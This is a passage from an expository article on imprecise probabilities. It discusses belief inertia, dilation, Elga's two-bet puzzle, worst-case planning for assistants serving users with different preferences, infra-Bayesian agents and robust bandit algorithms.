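This is 0 when $q$ is 0 and 1 when $q$ is 1, and it takes every value in between as $q$ increases. After ten choices of A, for example, a member that began at 1 in 59,050 has reached 0.5. Removing 0 and 1 from the set doesn't help, because members that began close enough to 0 are still close to 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *belief inertia* and traces it at least to Levi's 1980 work.

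Inertia is a fault only if the set represents ignorance. A developer who includes every mix of users in the set because she wants to judge each response by the group it serves worst has no reason to narrow the set after a survey. But if the set represents the chatbot's ignorance about one user, inertia makes the chatbot's questions useless, because the answers don't narrow the set.

Walley thought a completely open set was a trivial model that would lead to trivial conclusions, and he recommended starting with one that is nearly open. With a range of 0.01 to 0.99, four choices of A raise the lower bound to 0.45. With a range of 0.001 to 0.999, they raise it only to 0.075, and the chatbot needs about two more to reach 0.45. The philosopher Susanna Rinard, whose objection Lyon discusses, points out that any such starting range seems arbitrary. That is awkward for people who adopted sets to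 avoid arbitrary numbers.

Another remedy is to discard members that gave the evidence a low probability, using the 15% likelihood cut described earlier. If the chatbot starts with the open set and makes the cut after four choices of A, it discards all starting values below about 0.14, and the updated interval runs from 0.93 to 1. The chatbot has to judge the starting values on the whole record. If it instead applies the cut after each answer and then forgets the answer, it never discards anything, because even the worst member gives the next choice of A a third of the best member's probability, which is above the 15% cutoff.

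Discarding also gives up some caution. If only 5% of users belong to the first group, then 81% of those who choose A four times belong to it, which is well below the new lower bound of 0.93. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discarding still needs a precise formulation.

Lyon considers giving each probability a degree of membership in the set. Evidence can then shift these degrees towards 1 even though every probability stays in the set. But equal degrees, the obvious choice for someone who knows nothing, don't shift, so this approach also requires an arbitrary starting point. He proposes instead that someone with no evidence should have no degree of belief for a set to represent. That may be right about belief, but a chatbot still needs a starting point for its calculations.

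### When learning widens the interval

More information can also widen an interval. This is unsurprising when new evidence undermines old evidence, as when a trusted friend reveals that an earlier source was lying. *Dilation* is stranger because the interval widens whatever the person learns.

Suppose an interface shows two responses side by side and uses a fair coin to decide whether A goes on the left. The log records only whether the user clicked left or right. The developer thinks the probability $p$ that the user prefers A is between 0.3 and 0.9. Before she reads the log, her probability that A was on the left is exactly 0.5. If the user clicked left, A was on the left only if the user prefers A, and vice versa, so her probability becomes $p$, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. If the user clicked right, it becomes $1-p$, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. Either way, her probability goes from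 exactly 0.5 to an interval 0.6 wide.

The philosopher Roger White considers this a defect. In his version, $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so the interval is also 0 to 1 after either result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that someone who knows she will have a certain attitude tomorrow, whatever she learns, should already have it today. He also finds it strange that seemingly irrelevant evidence should change her belief.

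Defenders reply that the click is relevant, but nobody knows in which direction. It would be irrelevant only if $p$ were exactly 0.5. Each member of the set also satisfies White's principle, because under that member the updated probability is equally likely to be $p$ or $1-p$, and these average to 0.5. Ten people with different precise values of $p$ would agree before reading the log and disagree afterwards without any of them having made a mistake.

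*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) argues that whether dilation is bad depends on what the interval means. If the interval estimates a true probability, as a confidence interval does, a method that is certain to widen it is counterproductive. But dilation isn't undesirable merely because precise probabilities rule it out, and the paper judges an inference by the quality of the action it recommends. In the click example, the wider interval correctly describes what the developer believes about A's position, but it would be a poor measure of how much she knows, since she has strictly more information than before. A chatbot that stops asking questions when its intervals widen could therefore stop for the wrong reason.

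### Elga's two bets

Imprecise probabilities cause trouble in a series of choices even when the person choosing learns nothing between them. Elga (2010) uses this problem in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* to argue that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise probabilities.

1. A person who cares only about money thinks the probability $x$ of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8.
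2. She is about to receive two offers, one straight after the other, and she knows this in advance. The *dry bet* wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. The *rain bet* wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry.
3. The dry bet is worth $15-25x$ dollars, which could be anything from −5 to 12.5. The rain bet is worth $25x-10$, which could be anything from −7.5 to 10. Rules that leave incomparable options open therefore let her refuse each bet.
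4. If she refuses both, she gets nothing. Accepting both would have earned her $5 in any weather.

Someone with a precise probability can't refuse both bets, because the dry bet is attractive whenever $x$ is below 0.6 and the rain bet whenever $x$ is above 0.4. Elga's main premise is that refusing both is irrational. He admits that he has no further argument for it and invites readers to imagine someone doing it. He also considers a rule that treats the interval as its midpoint, 0.45. Under that rule she accepts both bets, but her betting prices are fixed exactly, which defeats the purpose of having an interval.

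A person who uses Gamma-maximin can predict her second choice before making the first. Mahtani (2016) sets out the calculation in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. If she has accepted the dry bet, adding the rain bet guarantees her 5, while the expected value of stopping there could be as low as −5, so she will add it. If she has refused the dry bet, the expected value of the rain bet could be as low as −7.5, so she will refuse that too. Her first choice is therefore between a certain 5 and nothing, and she accepts both bets. Elga (2012) concedes the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

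Foresight doesn't help an agent who uses maximality or E-admissibility. If the probability of rain is 0.1, holding only the dry bet is worth 12.5, so both rules also allow her to refuse the rain bet after accepting the dry one, and she can't predict what she will do. Mahtani argues that people with imprecise probabilities have unstable betting behaviour in any case, which undermines replies that depend on predicting it. This is less of a problem for a program with a fixed rule, if it is given the upcoming choices in advance. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) proposes another rule that gives the intuitive answer to Elga's puzzle, then presents a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid.

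**Earlier choices could restrict later ones.** Once she refuses the dry bet, she could drop every probability at which it was worth taking. This leaves 0.6 to 0.8, so she then accepts the rain bet. Elga objects that her choice is not evidence about the weather. Under this rule, putting on a raincoat would make someone confident of rain. She could instead keep her beliefs and stick to a plan. But Elga argues that a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the rain bet differently because of an offer she has already refused.

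One response is to accept the loss. Levi saw no obligation to use the same probability for two separate choices. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that reasonable imprecise choice is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they accept rules that permit, but don't require, refusing both bets, and that they think Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong a conclusion. But a program must either accept or refuse each bet, and one that refuses whenever the rule doesn't settle the choice will refuse both every time.

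### Requests that arrive one at a time

The same thing can happen to an assistant that serves people with different tastes. Suppose a team asks it to plan Friday evening, and later Saturday evening. Half the team loves concerts and hates football, and the other half has the opposite tastes. Everyone is content with dinner.

| Friday, then Saturday | Concert lovers | Football lovers |
|---|---|---|
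| Dinner, dinner | 0 | 0 |
| Concert, dinner | 15 | −10 |
| Dinner, match | −10 | 15 |
| Concert, match | 5 | 5 |

An assistant that applies Gamma-maximin to each request separately picks dinner twice, even though everyone would be happier with a concert and a match. Every possible weighting of the two camps therefore ranks the two dinners below the concert and the match. Someone reviewing the choices one at a time would miss this, because each dinner would seem a sensible compromise.

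Each reply to Elga has a different effect here. Planning ahead works if the assistant knows on Friday that Saturday's request is coming. If it only guesses and the request never arrives, the football lovers are left at −10. Letting earlier choices restrict later ones is worse. After picking dinner on Friday, the assistant would keep only the weightings that favour dinner over a concert, those that give concert lovers less than 40% of the weight. All of these favour the match on Saturday. The assistant would be consistent, but only because it had sided with the football lovers. If Saturday's request had come first, it would have sided with the concert lovers.

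Accepting the loss is sensible when each request comes from different people, because a good Saturday for one team doesn't make up for another team's bad Friday. For a single team, the assistant should judge the weekend as a whole. It can learn to do this through max-min training that scores whole conversations, because the training then adds up each camp's gains and losses before taking the minimum.

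### Worst-case plans that change halfway

A cautious person may abandon her best plan after learning something, even if she foresaw exactly how it would affect her choice. Suppose the developer with the click log holds a ticket worth 10 points if A was on the left, and after reading the log she can swap it for a certain 4 points. Before she reads the log, the ticket's expected value is exactly 5 under every admissible probability, so her best plan is to keep it. But the ticket's lower expectation falls to 3 if the log records a left click and to 1 if it records a right click. Under Gamma-maximin she swaps in both cases and ends up with 4 points, so she would have given up as much as one point to avoid reading the log. Elga notes this consequence when he concedes that Gamma-maximin survives his two bets, and he credits Seidenfeld with the first proof that the rule sometimes requires paying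 to avoid relevant information.

Her plan changes because different members of the set are worst in the two cases. After a left click, the worst member is $p=0.3$, and after a right click it is $p=0.9$. No single member is worst in both. Making the set *rectangular* removes the conflict. A rectangular set contains every combination of one member's probabilities for what she will observe with any members' probabilities after each observation. Its worst case can therefore be found step by step:

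$$\underline{E}(f)=\underline{E}\big(\underline{E}(f\mid Y)\big),$$

where $f$ is the payoff of a plan and $Y$ is the observation. In the example, the probability that A was on the left now starts at anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The lower end combines 0.3 after a left click with 0.1 after a right click, each click having a probability of one half.

The ticket's lower expectation is now 2 from the beginning, so the developer plans to swap it and does. She is now consistent, but only because she stopped treating the coin as fair, though she knows it is, and she still gets 4 points instead of 5. Rectangular sets therefore make plans stable by adding caution, but they don't recover the point lost by changing her mind. A developer enlarges the set in the same way when she takes the minimum over groups separately for each response, as if the user could change groups between responses.

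### Infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy and others, is designed to keep plans consistent without enlarging the set. Each member of the set has a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and assigns a payoff $f$ the value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the update adds the value the plan would have earned under those possibilities to the offset instead of discarding it.

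After a left click, the ticket is worth $5p$ points under the member with probability $p$, plus an offset of $5(1-p)$ for the right click that didn't happen, so the total is 5 for every $p$. Swapping is worth $2+5(1-p)$, which falls to 2.5 at $p=0.9$. The developer therefore keeps the ticket, as planned, and rescaling the members afterwards doesn't change this. But her choice then depends on what she would have won after a click that never happened, and Elga's objection to planning rules applies here too.

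*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agents of this kind and tests them mainly on *bandits*, which are repeated choices between slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payoffs. When the agent's set had only one member, its behaviour exactly matched that of an ordinary Bayesian agent in four environments.

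In another test, one arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm. At worst, this loses 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm, while always pulling the first could lose 0.5. However, each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme case, and the researchers note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent wouldn't switch even if the first arm kept paying more, which is correct only if past payouts don't help predict future ones.

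The most informative test had one arm that gave a reward 70% of the time and another that gave one 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent learned in the ordinary way which arm gave rewards more often, but it did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. Regret is the expected loss compared with an agent that knows everything.

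| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65.0% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

A second Bayesian baseline, which explores by acting on a randomly sampled hypothesis, did almost as badly with the wrong prior, at 595.2. So caution helped greatly when the Bayesian prior was badly wrong, made no difference when the prior was right about the danger, and led to about a hundred times as much regret when the world was mostly safe.

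The wrong prior was extreme. The regrets imply that one pull of the dangerous arm loses about 9.6 points on average in a risky world, while avoiding it loses 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian who knew which arm gave the higher reward would therefore avoid the dangerous arm if she gave the risky world more than about a 4% chance, as many ordinary priors do. Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the rules and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. None of these tests involves a plan with several steps, so they don't show whether the offsets keep long plans consistent in practice.

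### What a cautious learner can compute

The infra-Bayesian agent in the trap test avoided inertia by separating what it could learn from what it couldn't. *Robust bandits* build this separation into the problem. Each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set over outcomes. In each round the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution in that arm's set, and the learner sees the outcome. The learner can find out which hypothesis is true, but it can't predict the adversary's next choice. Regret therefore compares the learner's payoff with the highest payoff any arm guarantees, rather than with the payoff of the arm that happened to do best.

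*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an algorithm for when the reward is linear, linear equations define the possible average outcomes, and both arms and outcomes lie in a ball. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The algorithm keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible and scores each arm by its worst outcome, with a growing penalty for outcomes outside the region. It plays the arm with the highest score until the observed average is too far from the region, then enlarges the region to include that average.

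Because the region starts small, the algorithm scores untried arms optimistically, even though it scores each arm by its worst case. Its regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. A simpler version has regret of about $T^{2/3}$. Both rates are slower than $T$, so the average regret per round shrinks over time. Ignoring constants, total regret over 10,000 rounds is 100 for the first version and 464 for the simpler one.

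Small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. Two examples are letting the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball and letting the arms fill a general polytope. The simplex case matters for applying the method to labels, because probabilities over three or more possible answers form a simplex. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard.

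Both papers concern uncertainty about the environment, not disagreement about preferences. The agent knows how good each outcome is but not which outcomes will occur. A developer could treat the next user's group as part of the outcome and her satisfaction as the reward, which would turn a credal set over groups into a robust bandit problem. But the learner has to see the outcome after every round, and a chatbot seldom finds out which group a user belonged to or how satisfied she was.
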